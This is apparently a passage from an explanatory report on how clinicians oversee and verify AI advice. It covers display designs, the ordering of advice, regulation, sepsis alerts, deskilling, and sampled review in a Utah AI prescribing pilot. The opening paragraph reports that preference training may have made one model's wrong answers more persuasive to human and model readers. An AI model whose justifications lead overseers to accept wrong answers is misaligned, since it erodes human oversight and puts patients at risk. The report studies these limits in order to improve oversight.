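More accurate models did not have better scores, and often had some of the lowest. Readers had accepted some wrong answers to school mathematics problems when they saw no justification. With one model's justifications, they correctly rejected 71.7% of these answers before the model went through direct preference optimization and 60.2% afterwards. This training stage, which teaches a model to favour better-rated answers over worse-rated ones, may have made wrong answers more persuasive. Most of the readers were language models, whose judgements agreed only moderately with those of 19 students. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The study covered mathematics and factual questions, so it supports the general idea but does not show how clinicians would respond.

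Differences in how hard advice is to check could explain why AI helps with some medical tasks and not others. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis of a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing the patient. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on complex written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps the physicians could not tell when to trust GPT-4, but the trial did not test this, and they may instead have used it badly.

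Some answers are hard to verify with any display. Drawing a path through a maze proves that it has a way out, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every path. Similarly, a radiologist can check a suspected tumour by looking at it, but has to search the whole image to confirm that there isn't one. This may be why the British readers did so badly on the cancers the AI had missed.

### Displays designed for checking

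Several groups have built displays meant to make clinicians check an AI's advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for 6 of the 24 images. Half the participants could open a card that gave the part of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for.

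| When the advice was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements between advice and X-ray, per image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Accepted the advice without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The cards led people to look back at the X-ray more often when the advice was wrong, as intended. But the difference in the last row is only about 9 decisions out of 168, and Han and colleagues do not claim that the cards improved accuracy. Looking at the evidence helps only people who can interpret it, and participants accepted more than 40% of the wrong advice even with a card available.

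Showing clinicians the original evidence may be safer than showing them a model's account of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. Both retrieved passages and written explanations made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But compared with having only the document, explanations increased reliance on the AI, while passages reduced it. For an agent that orders medicines, this suggests showing the pharmacist the allergy record rather than a statement that the agent has checked it.

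The two designs that improved safety in the imaging review both made clinicians compare possibilities. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the ten clinicians who used it were more accurate than with a single prediction. The other, called "frictional AI", deliberately made the decision slightly harder by showing similar past cases, which clinicians had to compare with their own patient. Accuracy among its 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think this active comparison is why both designs work. That is plausible, but 26 clinicians in total are too few to justify routine use of either design.

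A simpler form of friction is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites studies in which this reduced overreliance. The London sepsis experiment used the same order. But people may then hold on to a wrong first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The right order therefore depends partly on whether the doctor or the system is more likely to be wrong.

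Each of these designs takes time, which matters more with an agent. A doctor could choose a dose before seeing each of the 18 recommendations in a 72-hour sepsis treatment, but nobody could do the same for every database search an agent makes. A hospital would have to decide which steps, such as placing an order or stopping a drug, justify the effort.

### Review in practice

American law relies on clinicians to check some software advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as an AI system that reads mammograms or chest X-rays.

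The University of Michigan reported in 2023 that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had also asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows the weakness of this approach, because clinicians could see what the biased models relied on and still followed them. A regulator could instead ask developers to show that clinicians who see a display of the model's logic reject wrong advice more often than clinicians who don't.

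Clinicians reviewing individual cases can also miss a fault that is obvious across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these rates from their own experience.

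Clinicians may also become worse at checking as they get used to AI. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

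A pilot in Utah moves from individual review to sampling. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

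If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the limits would double. Physicians would probably notice more errors if they chose a treatment for each patient before seeing what the AI had prescribed.
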